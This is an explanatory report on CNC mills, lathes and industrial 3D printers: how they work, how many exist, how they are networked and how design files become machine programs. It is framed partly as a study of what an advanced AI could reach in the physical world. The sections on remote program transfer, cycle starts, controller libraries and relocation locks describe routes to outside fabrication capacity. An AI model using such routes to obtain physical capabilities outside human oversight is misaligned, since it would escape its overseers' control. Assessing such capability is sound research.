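# Networked CNC machine tools and industrial 3D printers as general-purpose fabrication capacity

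## What CNC machines and industrial 3D printers do

A machine tool is a powered machine, commonly a mill, lathe or grinder, that shapes metal or other solid material. Under computer numerical control (CNC), a program guides the tool's movements instead of a machinist's hands. An industrial 3D printer also follows a program, but it builds a part in layers (additive manufacturing) instead of cutting it out of a block. Either machine makes a different part when someone loads a different file, and online services now sell parts made on these machines to anyone who uploads a design.

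An actuator, in the broad sense, is any machine through which software changes the physical world, such as a motorised valve, a robot arm or a lathe. A CNC mill takes its instructions as text and makes solid objects in a huge variety of shapes, though people who think about what an advanced AI could do outside a computer tend to think first of robots. Whether that flexibility would matter more to an AI than robots built for single tasks depends on how cutting and printing work, as does the amount of human work these machines still need between the file and the finished part.

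### Cutting

A mill cuts with a spinning tool that has sharp edges on its side and end. A vice or fixture grips the block while the edges shave away the excess material. Dassault Systèmes' *CNC Milling Finishing and Design Guidelines* describes the usual three-axis layout, in which the tool spins and moves up and down while the bed carries the block back and forth and side to side. *Machining (CNC, or Manual)*, a page from a UC Davis workshop, lists many rigid metals and plastics as suitable. Aluminium cuts much faster than stainless steel or titanium.

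On a lathe, the workpiece spins instead, and a fixed cutting edge travels along it. This process, called turning, makes shafts, bushings and screws. Protolabs Network, an online manufacturing service, rates turning as the cheapest CNC operation per part, but a plain lathe can only make shapes with rotational symmetry. Flats and off-centre holes need a mill afterwards, or a machine that combines turning and milling.

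Grinding uses an abrasive wheel to remove thin layers, often hundredths of a millimetre per pass. It usually comes last, on surfaces that must be exact or on steel that is too hard to mill economically.

Engineers specify precision as a tolerance, the permitted deviation from a stated dimension. An international scale sorts tolerances into grades, with lower numbers for tighter tolerances. King Saud University's lecture slides *Fits and Tolerances* place grinding at grade 6, lathe turning at grade 8 and milling at grade 10. For a dimension of 30 mm, grade 6 allows a total variation of 13 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) and grade 7 allows 21 µm. Each further grade allows about 60% more, which puts grade 10 near 85 µm, roughly the width of a human hair.

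Good mills beat that figure. Protolabs' *Basic Design Guidelines* lists ±0.13 mm for milling in the company's own factory but ±0.02 mm through its network of outside suppliers, and Xometry, a competing service, sells machined parts to grades 6, 7 and 8. The looser factory figure therefore probably reflects a choice to do fast, standardised work more than a limit of milling. Greater precision does take longer, though. The University of Florida's *Typical Tolerances of Manufacturing Processes* warns student designers that achievable tolerances widen as parts get bigger, and that production time rises exponentially as the required surface gets smoother. It estimates that specifying needlessly smooth surfaces can raise a part's cost tenfold.

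### Axes and G-code

An axis is a direction in which a machine can move under program control. X, Y and Z are straight lines at right angles to one another, and A, B and C are rotations about those lines. A five-axis machine adds two of the rotations by tilting the table or the spindle, so the tool can reach several sides of a part without anyone unclamping it. Some five-axis machines tilt the part, lock it and then cut in three axes. Others move all five axes at once, which suits twisted surfaces such as turbine blades.

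The instructions for these motions are usually in G-code, a family of languages with many dialects. Kramer, Proctor and Messina, in *The NIST RS274NGC Interpreter*, describe US government software that reads one dialect and can drive machines with three to six axes. LinuxCNC, a free control program for machine tools, still uses a language based on that dialect. A short fragment in it looks like this:

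```
G21 G90 G94 S6000 M3
G0 X-10 Y25 Z-2
G1 X50 F600
```

Suppose the left edge of an aluminium block is at X = 0, its front edge at Y = 0 and its top at Z = 0. The spindle holds a cutter 10 mm wide to the left of the block, not touching it.

| Word | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| G21 | Lengths are in millimetres |
| G90 | Coordinates are positions measured from zero, not distances from the last position |
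| G94 | Feed rates are distances per minute |
| S6000 | Spindle speed of 6,000 revolutions per minute |
| M3 | Start the spindle, clockwise |
| G0 | Move in a straight line at the machine's top travel speed |
| X-10 | End 10 mm to the left of the block |
| Y25 | End 25 mm in from the front edge |
| Z-2 | End 2 mm below the level of the top surface |
| G1 | Move in a straight line at the programmed feed rate |
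| X50 | End 50 mm to the right of the left edge, with Y and Z unchanged |
| F600 | Feed at 600 mm per minute |

The last line cuts a slot 10 mm wide and 2 mm deep in six seconds. Multiplying width, depth and feed rate shows that this cut, a gentle one for aluminium, removes 12 cm³ of metal a minute, or 720 cm³ an hour.

The fragment doesn't describe the block. If someone had clamped it 20 mm too far to the left, the second line would drive the tool into the block's side at full travel speed. The program is correct only if a person, or some other system, has set up the machine to match it. Writing the code is easier than this setup, since computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software generates most of it from the design.

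### Building in layers

The main industrial process for printing metal is laser powder-bed fusion. *TransMatch* (2025), a paper on spotting defects in printed metal, describes the cycle. A recoater spreads a thin layer of alloy powder over a plate, a laser melts the powder along the part's cross-section, the platform drops, and the recoater spreads the next layer. TU Dortmund's *Powder bed machine for additive manufacturing, DMG MORI Lasertec 30 SLM* describes a machine whose build space is a 300 mm cube. It prints in layers of 20 to 100 µm under argon and accepts tool steel, stainless steel, titanium, aluminium and nickel alloys, among others.

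The process is slow. *Microstructure engineering of Ti-6Al-4V in laser powder bed fusion* (2026) describes printing small blocks of a common titanium alloy, 18.9 mm tall, in 210 layers. The 485-watt laser moved at up to 1,800 mm per second, and at that speed it delivered about 40 joules to each cubic millimetre. Dividing the power by that energy gives a build rate of 12 mm³ a second, or about 44 cm³ (three tablespoons) an hour, not counting the time spent spreading powder. At the slowest laser speed, the rate was a third of that.

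Printing is slow partly because heat builds up in the part, which can restrict printing speed and leave damaging stresses, according to *Additive Manufacturing for Advanced Quantum Technologies* (2025). The laser's spot size and the powder's grain size also limit the detail. Makers raise output by adding lasers. For a printer with 16 lasers and a build space of 1,310 × 1,310 × 1,650 mm, the Chinese company Farsoon gives a figure of 1,440 cm³ an hour in the same titanium alloy, or 90 cm³ per laser, TCT Magazine reports. But a researcher at the German laser institute Fraunhofer ILT (2024) says that costs rise at least in proportion to the number of lasers, and that real jobs cannot always use them all equally.

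Printers can also work faster by using coarser material. Laserinstitut Hochschule Mittweida's *LPBF-XXL for the additive manufacturing of m³ metal parts* (2026) describes a machine with a build space of 2 × 2 × 1 m that melts up to 10 kg of metal an hour from granules more than 200 µm across. The smallest feature it can form is over 3 mm, compared with about 0.15 mm for the metal printing that Protolabs sells. Most machines on the market are far smaller than either of these very large printers. Stevenson's *3D Systems Showed Metal, Wax and Resin Updates at Formnext* (2026) describes a three-laser model with a build space of 350 mm on each side. The largest model in Nikon's *Launched "MACHX", New Series of Semi-large Metal 3D Printers*, due on sale in June 2027, has a build space of 450 × 450 × 1,000 mm.

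Industrial 3D printers use three main processes for plastics. Selective laser sintering is the most similar to metal printing. A laser heats nylon or another powder until the grains fuse, which *Reference Dataset and Benchmark for Reconstructing Laser Parameters from On-axis Video* (2023) distinguishes from the complete melting typical of metal. The loose powder supports the parts, so operators can pack many of them through the whole depth of the bed. Printing the full depth of a 431 mm bed takes about a day, with some 4,300 layers of 0.1 mm at 20 seconds each.

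Extrusion printers push molten plastic through a nozzle and lay it down as a bead. All3DP's *New Printers at Formnext 2025* (2025) covers machines ranging from hobbyist filament printers to large-format models that take plastic pellets. A printer laying a bead 0.4 mm wide and 0.2 mm high at 100 mm a second deposits about 29 cm³ of plastic an hour. Wider nozzles deposit plastic faster but leave coarser ridges.

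Stereolithography hardens liquid resin with light. According to Machine Design, a tray sinks 0.05 to 0.15 mm into a basin of resin, an ultraviolet laser solidifies one slice, and the tray sinks again. A part 100 mm tall needs 1,000 layers of 0.1 mm, which take about eight hours at half a minute each. The parts are smooth and accurate. Two-photon polymerisation, a specialised variant with a tightly focused laser, forms details smaller than a micrometre on miniature parts.

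Most of the ranges below are what Protolabs offers customers, with the millimetre figures rounded. The grinding tolerance follows the grade scale, and the extrusion figures are rough norms.

| Process | Typical materials | Largest part | Tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milling | Aluminium, steel, titanium, rigid plastics | 2,000 × 1,500 × 200 mm (soft metals) | ±0.02 to ±0.13 mm |
| Turning | The same, as bar | 100 mm diameter, 229 mm long | ±0.13 mm |
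| Grinding | Hardened steel, ceramics | Depends on the machine | 0.013 mm in total at 30 mm |
| Metal powder-bed fusion | Steel, titanium, aluminium, nickel alloys | 400 × 800 × 500 mm | ±0.08 mm |
| Polymer sintering | Nylon | 482 × 482 × 431 mm | ±0.25 mm |
| Extrusion | Thermoplastics | About 1 m | A few tenths of a millimetre |
| Stereolithography | Light-hardening resins | 736 × 635 × 533 mm | ±0.05 mm |

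Milling takes longer when more material has to be removed, while printing takes longer when the part itself contains more material. A solid bracket therefore suits milling, while a hollow part with internal cooling channels may suit printing or be impossible to make without it. Modern Machine Shop's *MMS Looks Back* judged that printing had so far complemented CNC machining rather than replaced it. The speeds and tolerances above are consistent with that judgement, and many printed metal parts are milled afterwards anyway to make their surfaces accurate.

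### Where the machines came from

Numerical control grew out of aircraft work. In the 1940s John T. Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, began cutting templates from tables of computed points. With US Air Force funding, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on the problem and in 1952 demonstrated a milling machine controlled by holes punched in paper tape. *An Automatic Machine Tool* (Pease, 1952) was the first published account. Ten feet of tape ran the mill for an hour, according to the passage reproduced in Ragan's *Punch Tape Programmable Metal Mill from 1952*. By July 1956, Modern Machine Shop was telling readers that a tape made in one city could be sent by telephone to a machine anywhere in the world.

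Commercial 3D printing came three decades later. *Beyond Chuck Hull's Legacy* (2024) recounts that the American engineer Charles Hull filed for a patent on stereolithography on 8 August 1984. *#261 Stereolithography*, a landmark entry by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, credits an earlier application to Hideo Kodama of a research institute in Nagoya. Hull's company, 3D Systems, sold its first printer in 1987, and its early customers were mostly carmakers who wanted prototypes quickly.

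### What "general-purpose" means

A fabrication machine is general-purpose over a range of parts when switching from one part in that range to another costs mostly information and setup, and little or no new machinery. The cost of each part in a batch makes the definition concrete:

cost per part = (D + S + H) / n + m

D is the cost of preparing the design and the program, S is the cost of setting up the machine for the job, and H is the cost of hard tooling, such as a mould or die that fits only one product. The number of parts in the batch is n, and m is the cost of material, machine time and labour for each part. On a mill or a printer, H is close to zero, apart from the occasional special fixture. In injection moulding or stamping, H dominates. Vernon, in *Manufacturing and the US Economy*, an essay on why American factories struggle with small orders, writes that moulds and dies can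 take months to make and that production runs must reach hundreds of thousands of parts to pay for them. Once the mould exists, m is tiny, so dedicated machinery is cheaper at high volume.

A television programme by MIT (1959) already showed how little work it took to switch to a different part. The programmer Douglas Ross changed three statements, for a part's width, its length and the radius of the circle at its lower end, and the computer recalculated the rest of the shape. Ross said that once the tape was punched, a shop could make "as many or as few of these parts as you need."

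A small order can be expensive even when the machinery cost is low. According to Vernon, quoting, programming and billing add hundreds or thousands of dollars to a small order, and the steel in a steel part is only a few percent of its cost. Better software could reduce D a great deal, and a finished program costs nothing to copy. S is harder to reduce because every machine that runs the program has to be set up for it. The boundary between general-purpose and dedicated machinery is also less firm than the formula suggests, because general-purpose machines make much of the tooling used in mass production. Vernon notes that a machine can often cut a block of tool steel into a mould within hours.

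Some limits on the parts these machines can make are geometric. A cutter has to reach the surface it cuts, so a mill cannot hollow out a sealed cavity. Protolabs' *Design Guidelines* says that sharp inside corners will come out rounded to the radius of the tool. A printer can form internal passages, but they need openings to let loose powder out.

Materials also limit what these machines can make. Cutting needs stock stiff enough to hold its shape under the tool. A printer needs its material as a suitable powder, resin or filament, and someone must have worked out the settings for it. A nylon sintering machine cannot switch to titanium just by receiving a new file. Both kinds of machine usually produce a single piece of a single material, so they cannot make a motor or a computer chip.

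The size of part a factory can make depends on which machines it has bought. The 1959 programme showed a Boeing mill for wing skins with a bed about 80 feet (24 m) long, while the lathes in Protolabs' own factory take parts up to 100 mm in diameter. A workshop can widen its range by owning several kinds of machine, and a network of workshops can widen it much further.

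## How many machines exist and how they are connected

Nobody appears to have counted the world's CNC machine tools. Trade associations record how many machines their members make, and a few countries have surveyed their factories, but the only way to get a worldwide figure is to multiply yearly output by the number of years a machine stays in use. That gives about 7 million machines, though the inputs are rough and the true number could be anywhere from 4 million to 16 million.

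Market-research firms sell exact-looking estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. One report sold by GII values the 2025 CNC market at $83.47 billion, while others put it near $6 billion. Factory surveys and production statistics are a better place to start.

### What factory surveys found

The nearest thing to a recent census is a survey by UCIMU, the Italian machine-tool makers' association, which asked more than 2,000 firms with over 20 employees about the equipment they had in 2019. VareseNews' *L'età media delle macchine nell'industria metalmeccanica è la più alta* (2021) gives the total as 371,664 machines, including robots and presses as well as cutting machines. About 54% of them, or about 200,000, had numerical control. The average age was 14 years and 5 months, the highest since 1975, and 48% of the machines were over 20 years old.

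The 54% figure seems a little high. In 2014 the same survey found numerical control on 32% of 305,520 machines, or about 98,000, so the number of numerically controlled machines would have had to grow by roughly 103,000 in five years. Yet only 16.1% of the 2019 machines, about 60,000, were less than five years old. Firms may have retrofitted older machines or bought them second-hand, but a change in who answered the survey could also explain much of the gap.

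An older model covers the European Union as a whole. *Energy-Using Product Group Analysis* (Schischke, Hohwieler and colleagues, 2012) estimated the number of machines from yearly production plus imports minus exports, with an assumed service life for each type of machine. It estimated that there were 3.5 million metalworking machine tools in 2009, of which 750,000 were CNC machines, up from 350,000 in 1995. It forecast slightly more than 800,000 CNC machines for 2025.

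The data behind this model were poor. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported that European factories made nearly 600,000 metalworking machine tools in 2009, but the team cut that figure to 216,000 after plausibility checks. National surveys, scaled up to Europe, also gave very different totals for machines of all kinds: 2.7 million from a German survey of 1995, 1.5 million from an Italian survey of 2005 and 4.4 million from a French survey of 1998.

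The newer Italian survey provides a check on the CNC forecast. Italy made 21.5% of European machine-tool purchases in 2010. If it also has 21.5% of Europe's CNC machines, the 200,000 in the Italian count would imply about 930,000 across Europe, which is close to the forecast given that the Italian count includes robots.

Japan has also tried to count machines directly. The Japan Machinery Federation's *生産設備保有期間実態調査* (2018), which followed a similar survey in 2013, asked factories how many machines of each type and age they owned.

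### An estimate from yearly output

China makes far more machine tools than any other country. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025* reports output of about 870,000 metal-cutting machine tools for the year, up 9.7%, and about 773,000 industrial robots. Machine tool output in June 2026 was 18.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the bureau's *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026*. These figures leave out firms with annual revenue below 20 million yuan and do not separate CNC machines from manual ones. The estimate below therefore uses an assumed CNC share, which strongly affects the result.

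Japan's numbers are smaller but much cleaner. JMTBA's *2025年数値制御（NC）工作機械 生産実績等調査* (2026), a survey by the Japanese machine-tool builders' association, counted 41,855 numerically controlled machines from 72 firms in 2025, worth 1.1 trillion yen. Output has been higher. A longer JMTBA series (2026), covering all machine tools, shows 28,281 in 2009, 67,607 in 2010 and 85,483 in 2011.

For the rest of the world, the best available evidence is the value of production. Producers outside China and Japan made about $35 billion of machine tools in 2010, according to a trade survey that Schischke and colleagues reproduce. At Japan's average price of roughly $137,000 that year, this would be about 255,000 machines. Many were presses or manually controlled machines, so the estimate uses 100,000 to 200,000 CNC machines a year.

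Service life is also uncertain. For numerically controlled bending machines, Schischke and colleagues list estimates from 9.5 to 17 years. The Italian average age of 14 years and 5 months suggests a longer life. If firms bought the same number of machines every year and scrapped each one at the same age, the average age would be half the service life, which would then be almost 29 years. But the Italian average includes manual machines, and numerically controlled ones are probably newer.

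| Input | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese metal-cutting machines a year | 500,000 | 650,000 | 870,000 |
| Share of these with CNC | 35% | 45% | 60% |
| Japanese CNC machines a year | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| CNC machines a year from other countries | 100,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| All CNC machines a year | 315,000 | 493,000 | 782,000 |
| Years in service | 12 | 15 | 20 |
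| CNC machines in use | 3.8 million | 7.4 million | 15.6 million |

The low and middle columns use a figure below China's 2025 output because the calculation needs an average over the machines' service life, and output was much lower for part of the past decade. Raising the Chinese CNC share from 45% to 60% in the middle column would add about 1.5 million machines.

The European model gives a rough check. EU countries made about a fifth of the machine-tool purchases in the 2010 trade survey. If they also had a fifth of the world's CNC machines, their 750,000 would imply nearly 4 million worldwide in 2010. The real figure was probably lower, because China was buying heavily that year but had not yet built up a matching stock. Growth from that level to 7 million by 2025 is plausible, but growth to 16 million is hard to believe.

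Germany accounted for 41% of the EU's machine-tool purchases in 2008. If it had the same share of the 800,000 CNC machines in the forecast, it would have about 330,000. More recent German figures tend to be in money rather than numbers of machines. Machinery Market's *German machine tool industry eclipsed by China in 2025* (2026) reports that orders to German makers fell 3% in 2025, with orders from German customers down 16%.

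### American orders in 2026

US demand, by contrast, has risen. American Machinist's *Machine Tool Orders Topped $1B in September* (2026) reports that orders for metal-cutting and metal-forming machines were 38.0% higher in September than in August and 101.7% higher than a year before. Orders for the year to date were up 45.0%. AMT, the trade association that compiles these figures, counted $3.93 billion in orders for the first nine months of 2025 (AMT, 2025). The total for the same months of 2026 was therefore about $5.7 billion, almost as much as the $5.74 billion that *Manufacturing Technology Orders Set Record in December* gives for all of 2025.

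Some of September's jump probably comes from IMTS, a trade show held in Chicago every second September. But demand was already high before the show, and *Machine Tool Demand is Booming* (Brooks, 2026) reports record orders of $3.4 billion for the first half of the year.

Order value can double without the number of machines doubling. September 2025 had the highest order value for a September since 2022, yet AMT found that buyers ordered the second-smallest number of machines for a September since 2009. Customers are buying more expensive equipment, and *Machine Tool Demand Growing Stronger* (Brooks, 2026) points to the growing share of new machines that come with added automation.

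Orders also vary much more than the number of machines in use. Schischke and colleagues quote the example of a plant that has 100 machine tools and replaces five in a normal year. If its managers expect sales to grow by 5%, they may buy ten machines instead of five, which doubles the plant's orders but increases its stock by only 5%.

The order figures allow a guess at the American stock. Japan's 2025 output averaged about 26 million yen a machine, or $176,000 at 150 yen to the dollar. At that price, the $5.74 billion in American orders would buy about 33,000 machines, and 15 years of orders at that level would total roughly 490,000. This is very approximate, since the orders include presses and automation equipment, and American buyers may pay a different average price.

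The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturers' Value of Shipments* (2026) gives a much larger figure, $2.93 billion for metalworking machinery in September alone, but that category also includes moulds, dies and cutting tools, and the figure covers shipments from American factories rather than orders from American customers.

### The market for 3D printers

Industry analysts publish many revenue figures for 3D printing but few counts of machines. The most widely cited revenue total, from Wohlers Associates' *New Wohlers Report 2026 Values Additive Manufacturing Market at $24.2B*, is $24.2 billion for 2025, up 10.9% from the year before. Printing services, in which companies print parts for customers, made up 48% of that revenue, system sales and servicing 26%, materials 20% and software 6%. System sales grew by only 3.6%, while printing services grew by 15.5%. Wohlers Associates concludes that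 the industry is growing more by using the printers it has than by adding new ones.

Other analysts get very different totals for the same year:

| Source of the figure | 2025 total | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wohlers Associates | $24.2 billion | Printers, materials, software and services, broadly defined |
| AM Research | $16 billion | "Core" revenue, built up from data on individual vendors |
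| AMPOWER | €11.3 billion | Industrial metal and polymer printing, from over 300 interviews |
| CONTEXT | No comparable total | Mainly printer sales and shipments |

*3D Printing Market Hits $16B in 2025 as Growth Picks Up Again* attributes the differences to what each firm counts and how it collects its data. AM Research puts services at $8.53 billion, while Wohlers puts them at $11.7 billion, according to 3D Printing Industry. That accounts for about $3 billion of the $8 billion gap between the two highest totals. The remaining $5 billion must lie in printers, materials and software.

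AMPOWER first covered desktop polymer printers, those under €10,000, in its 2026 report. Masuch (2026), in *Uneven Growth in a Maturing Industry*, says that their sales recently grew by over 30%, compared with 6 to 8% for industrial systems, and that their revenue now almost matches that of industrial metal and polymer printers combined. Desktop printers must therefore far outnumber industrial ones, since one €200,000 industrial printer brings in as much revenue as a hundred desktop machines at €2,000 each.

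The desktop boom is therefore a poor guide to capacity for printing metal or large, accurate parts. In the first quarter of 2025, shipments of printers below $2,500 rose sharply while industrial shipments fell by 14%, according to CONTEXT data reported by 3D Printing Industry. Industrial shipments recovered slightly by the third quarter, almost entirely because of metal printers and Chinese suppliers.

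Industrial metal printers are rare compared with CNC machines. Sales of powder-bed fusion equipment came to slightly more than €1 billion in 2025, over 80% of the metal printing market, according to Masuch. At an assumed average price of €500,000, that is about 2,000 machines a year. Ten years of sales at that rate would total about 20,000 machines, several hundred times fewer than the middle estimate for CNC. The number of companies making powder-bed equipment rose from 96 to 107 in a year, but the ten largest took 78% of the revenue.

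### How many hours the machines work

A machine that exists may still be busy, broken or waiting for an operator. Utilisation is the share of time a machine spends working, and published figures depend heavily on which hours they count. A machine that cuts for six hours of an eight-hour shift has a utilisation of 75% of scheduled hours. If the factory runs one shift five days a week, the same machine cuts for only 18% of all hours in the year.

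Broad measurements of actual cutting time are scarce, and the best-known estimates are old. In 1980 the Machine Tool Task Force, a US study group, estimated that machines did productive work for 6% of the year's hours in low-volume production, 8% in medium-volume and 22% in high-volume, or an average of 1.4, 1.9 and 5.3 hours a day. Most of the lost time was nights, weekends and holidays when plants were closed.

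These percentages have probably risen since 1980, because modern machines change tools and load parts more quickly. Companies that sell monitoring software publish newer averages, but their customers are not a random sample of factories, and "running" can include time when a tool is moving without cutting. The 1980 figures still show how small the cutting share can be in a shop that makes many different parts, the kind of shop that matters most for general-purpose fabrication, but they are not a reliable measure of today's shops.

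If the world's 7 million or so CNC machines cut for an average of two hours a day, one extra hour each would add as much cutting time as 3.5 million new machines at the same rate of use. Factories would need about seven years to build that many at the middle estimate of output. Online ordering networks already sell some of this spare time, but much of it isn't readily usable. An idle lathe can't make a part that needs a five-axis mill, an old machine may no longer hold the required tolerance, and an empty workshop has nobody to set up the next job.

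Printers are better suited to long hours than machine tools, since one job can last all night. But they may still sit idle between jobs, and data on total hours of use are as hard to find for printers as for machine tools. Only 39% of the end users surveyed for the Wohlers report said that their printing operations consistently made a positive return, according to 3D Printing Industry. Low use may be one reason, because an expensive printer costs nearly as much when idle as when running.

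### Four levels of connection

Sending a program to a distant machine has been possible since the 1950s and is still one of the easier remote tasks. "Connected" can describe anything from a machine that reports whether it is running to one that starts a job on command.

| Level | What passes over the network | Whether someone has to be at the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading status | Running or stopped, current program, spindle speed, alarms | No |
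| Sending programs | A new G-code file | No, though an operator often selects the file at the panel |
| Changing settings | Tool lengths, the position of zero, speed limits | Not if the controller permits remote changes and something has taken the measurements |
| Starting a cycle | A command to begin cutting | Usually, except in an automated cell |

MTConnect, which AMT helped to start, is an open standard for reading machine status. A small program called an adapter translates the controller's own data into common terms, so that "spindle speed" means the same thing whoever made the machine. Another program, the agent, then publishes the data for other software to read. MTConnect is read-only by design, so an AI system with access to nothing else could see that a mill was idle but couldn't give it work.

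OPC UA is a broader standard for industrial equipment that lets software write values and call functions as well as read data. Each machine's maker decides which functions to expose, so a machine with OPC UA may not accept commands. Umati, a shared vocabulary for machine tools that German makers developed on top of OPC UA, initially covered mainly monitoring.

Programs usually reach a machine through a network folder, a USB stick or the controller maker's own software. Older machines may have only a serial port and very little memory. A computer can still send them a long program in pieces while they cut, which is called drip feeding.

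Changing settings remotely is more powerful and more dangerous. In the earlier example of the misplaced aluminium block, software could prevent the crash by shifting the machine's zero point 20 mm to the left, without changing the program. But a touch probe in the spindle, or a person if the machine has no probe, would first have to measure the block's position.

An operator normally starts the cycle by pressing a button on the control panel. In an automated cell, a robot or pallet changer loads the workpiece, and a separate controller sends the start signal once sensors confirm that the door is shut and the clamp is closed. The machine can accept that signal only if its builder provided for it, often as a paid option, and connecting a network cable doesn't add this capability.

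No survey seems to report what share of machines has reached each level, though the Italian one comes closest. VareseNews reports that 5.6% of machines in 2019 belonged to systems with digitally interconnected control and management, up from 2.5% in 2014. If the share grew by the same factor over the next five years, it would have reached only about one machine in eight by 2024. The survey doesn't separate machines that only send data from those that also accept programs or commands.

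Another 12.6% stood in production lines that handled tools, fixtures or materials automatically. These machines are the most likely to be able to start a job without an operator present. Many probably make the same few parts all year, though, so the figure doesn't show how many could be used for an unfamiliar job. A stand-alone mill in a job shop can make almost anything within its range, but it usually needs an operator to start it.

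Most new CNC machines have a network port, while older ones may need extra hardware even to transmit their status. Industrial printers are generally newer and already take jobs as files, so sending work to them is easier. Someone still has to load the material and clear away the last job before a remote start is useful.

### Controllers and relocation locks

The computer that runs a CNC machine, called the controller, often comes from a different company than the machine. Fanuc of Japan is the largest supplier of controllers. Other major suppliers include Siemens and Heidenhain in Germany and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan. Some machine builders, including Haas in the United States and Okuma in Japan, make their own. Chinese suppliers such as Huazhong CNC and GSK compete with the foreign brands in China.

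Because relatively few companies supply controllers, software written for one controller family can work with many machines. Fanuc offers a programming library called FOCAS that lets outside software read data, transfer programs and change settings on many of its controllers. Two machines with the same controller can still behave differently because each machine builder adds its own logic for doors, clamps, coolant and tool changers, so software that can load a program on both may be able to start only one. Security researchers have also found weaknesses in several makers' controllers, which gives factories a reason to keep their machines off the public internet.

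Some makers keep some control over their machines after the sale. Governments restrict exports of the most precise machine tools because they can make parts for weapons, and a buyer could try to evade the rules by moving a machine to another country. Several Japanese builders and the German-Japanese company DMG Mori therefore fit relocation detectors to some models. If the detector registers a move, the controller locks the machine. The owner then has to contact the maker, which can check where the machine is and who has it before unlocking it.

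There seems to be no public count of machines with such a lock. The lock also doesn't restrict what a machine makes if it isn't moved. It would hinder someone who bought a precise five-axis mill second-hand and moved it to a hidden workshop, but not someone who paid the mill's existing owner to make a part from a design they sent.

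## From a design file to machine instructions

Before a machine can make a part, a person or software has to turn the design into a program. For a printer, software does nearly all of this. For a mill or lathe, a programmer still makes many of the decisions, which depend on how metal behaves as well as on the part's shape. For many parts, the best language models now write programs that are accurate in simulation. But the simulations leave out clamping and the bending of the workpiece, which caused some of the worst mistakes in earlier tests.

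### The steps for a machined part

The process usually starts with a CAD model that describes a solid by its exact faces and edges. The wall of a hole, for example, is a cylinder with a stated radius. A drawing often comes with the model to supply details the model leaves out. Designers commonly model a threaded hole as a plain cylinder and put the thread size, tolerances and surface smoothness on the drawing.

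Suppose the part is an aluminium bracket with a rectangular pocket in its top, a threaded hole in the pocket's floor and a plain hole through one side. The programmer and the CAM software between them have to settle the following:

| Step | What it settles | For the bracket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature recognition | Which faces make up each hole, pocket or slot | One pocket, one threaded hole, one plain hole |
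| Stock | Size and form of the raw material | A sawn block slightly larger than the bracket |
| Clampings | Which way up the block sits and where the vice grips it | Top up, then on its side, then upside down |
| Order of operations | What to cut first | The pocket before the hole in its floor |
| Tools | A cutter for each operation | A 10 mm cutter, a 5 mm drill, an M6 tap |
| Toolpaths | The route of each cutter | Loops that clear the pocket layer by layer |
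| Speeds and feeds | How fast the tool spins and advances | 6,000 revolutions and 600 mm a minute |
| Post-processing | The G-code dialect | Code for the shop's own controller |
| Simulation | Whether the program leaves the right shape and hits nothing | A check before any metal is at risk |

*MillBill* (2026) describes an experimental system that automates most of these steps for three-axis mills. A neural network first assigns each face to one of 24 kinds of feature, such as a blind hole or a rectangular pocket, and groups the faces that belong together. Ordinary geometry software then measures each feature's width and depth from the exact model.

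Choosing the clampings is hard because a tool can't always reach a surface that is visible from above. The holder is much wider than the cutter. If a 6 mm cutter sticks 30 mm out of a 40 mm holder, it can't reach the floor of a pocket 20 mm wide and 50 mm deep, because the holder would hit the rim first. The software therefore tests which regions each available cutter can reach from each of six directions. It starts with the direction that gives access to the most metal and adds another only if it exposes enough additional metal.

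The system starts with the order of operations used in standard shop practice. The mill cuts reference faces first, then removes most of the excess metal across the whole part before making the accurate finishing cuts. It then makes the holes by cutting a shallow starting mark, drilling, and threading. It removes sharp edges last.

A toolpath has to allow for the cutter's width. When a 10 mm cutter cuts a pocket 60 mm by 40 mm, the centre of the tool must stay inside a rectangle 50 mm by 30 mm. Roughing passes also stop short of the final surface, typically by a few tenths of a millimetre, so that a finishing pass can remove the rest with less force.

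Two formulas give the speeds and feeds:

spindle speed = 1,000 × cutting speed / (π × cutter diameter)

feed rate = spindle speed × number of teeth × feed per tooth

Cutting speed is how fast the cutting edge moves through the metal. In the earlier G-code fragment, a cutter 10 mm in diameter turned at 6,000 revolutions a minute, so its edges moved at 188 metres a minute. If it had two teeth, the feed per tooth, or how far the cutter advances for each tooth's cut, was 0.05 mm at the feed rate of 600 mm a minute. Tables give suitable cutting speeds and feeds per tooth for each metal and type of cutter, but a long, thin tool or a flexible part needs lower values.

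The post-processor then translates the toolpaths into the dialect of a particular controller. Small errors in this step can break tools. An M6 thread advances 1 mm per turn, so a tap turning at 500 revolutions a minute must move down at exactly 500 mm a minute. The *MillBill* team produced its G-code with FreeCAD, a free design program, and had to rewrite the tapping commands in the generic output to keep the tap's rotation and descent matched.

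Simulation can check the finished shape, check for collisions, or do both. Checking for collisions requires models of the vice, the tool holder and often the machine itself. If the vice is not modelled, a program that mills into it can still pass the simulation.

### Why printing needs fewer steps

A program called a slicer does the equivalent job for a printer. It cuts the CAD model into horizontal layers, traces the outline of each one and fills the inside with a pattern of lines. The output may be G-code or, for many laser machines, the maker's own file format.

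3D printing eliminates several of the hardest decisions in machining. The printer works only on the top layer, so nothing blocks the nozzle or laser. The part stays on its build plate or in its bed of powder, so nobody has to plan how to clamp and reclamp it during the build. The printer usually has one tool, and the layers determine the order of work.

The remaining choices are mainly the part's orientation, the print settings and the supports. On an extrusion printer with a bead 0.4 mm wide and layers 0.2 mm high, each layer of a wall leaning at 45° extends 0.2 mm past the one below, so half of the new bead rests on that layer. At 70° from vertical, each layer would extend 0.55 mm, more than the bead's width, so the slicer would add a removable support. Metal printing is harder to get right because heat can warp the part, so a file that slices without errors can still fail in the machine.

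### Making the CAD model

An AI that designed its own parts would also have to produce the CAD model. Language models usually do this by writing code. A few lines in CadQuery, a programming library for CAD, can draw a rectangle, extend it into a block and cut a hole through it.

*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 17,900 such programs in 106 families of industrial parts, including gears, springs and brackets. In one task, models had to recreate a part from four views of it. In May 2026, they often got the rough outer shape right but missed fine details, or replaced a twisted shape with a simple extrusion.

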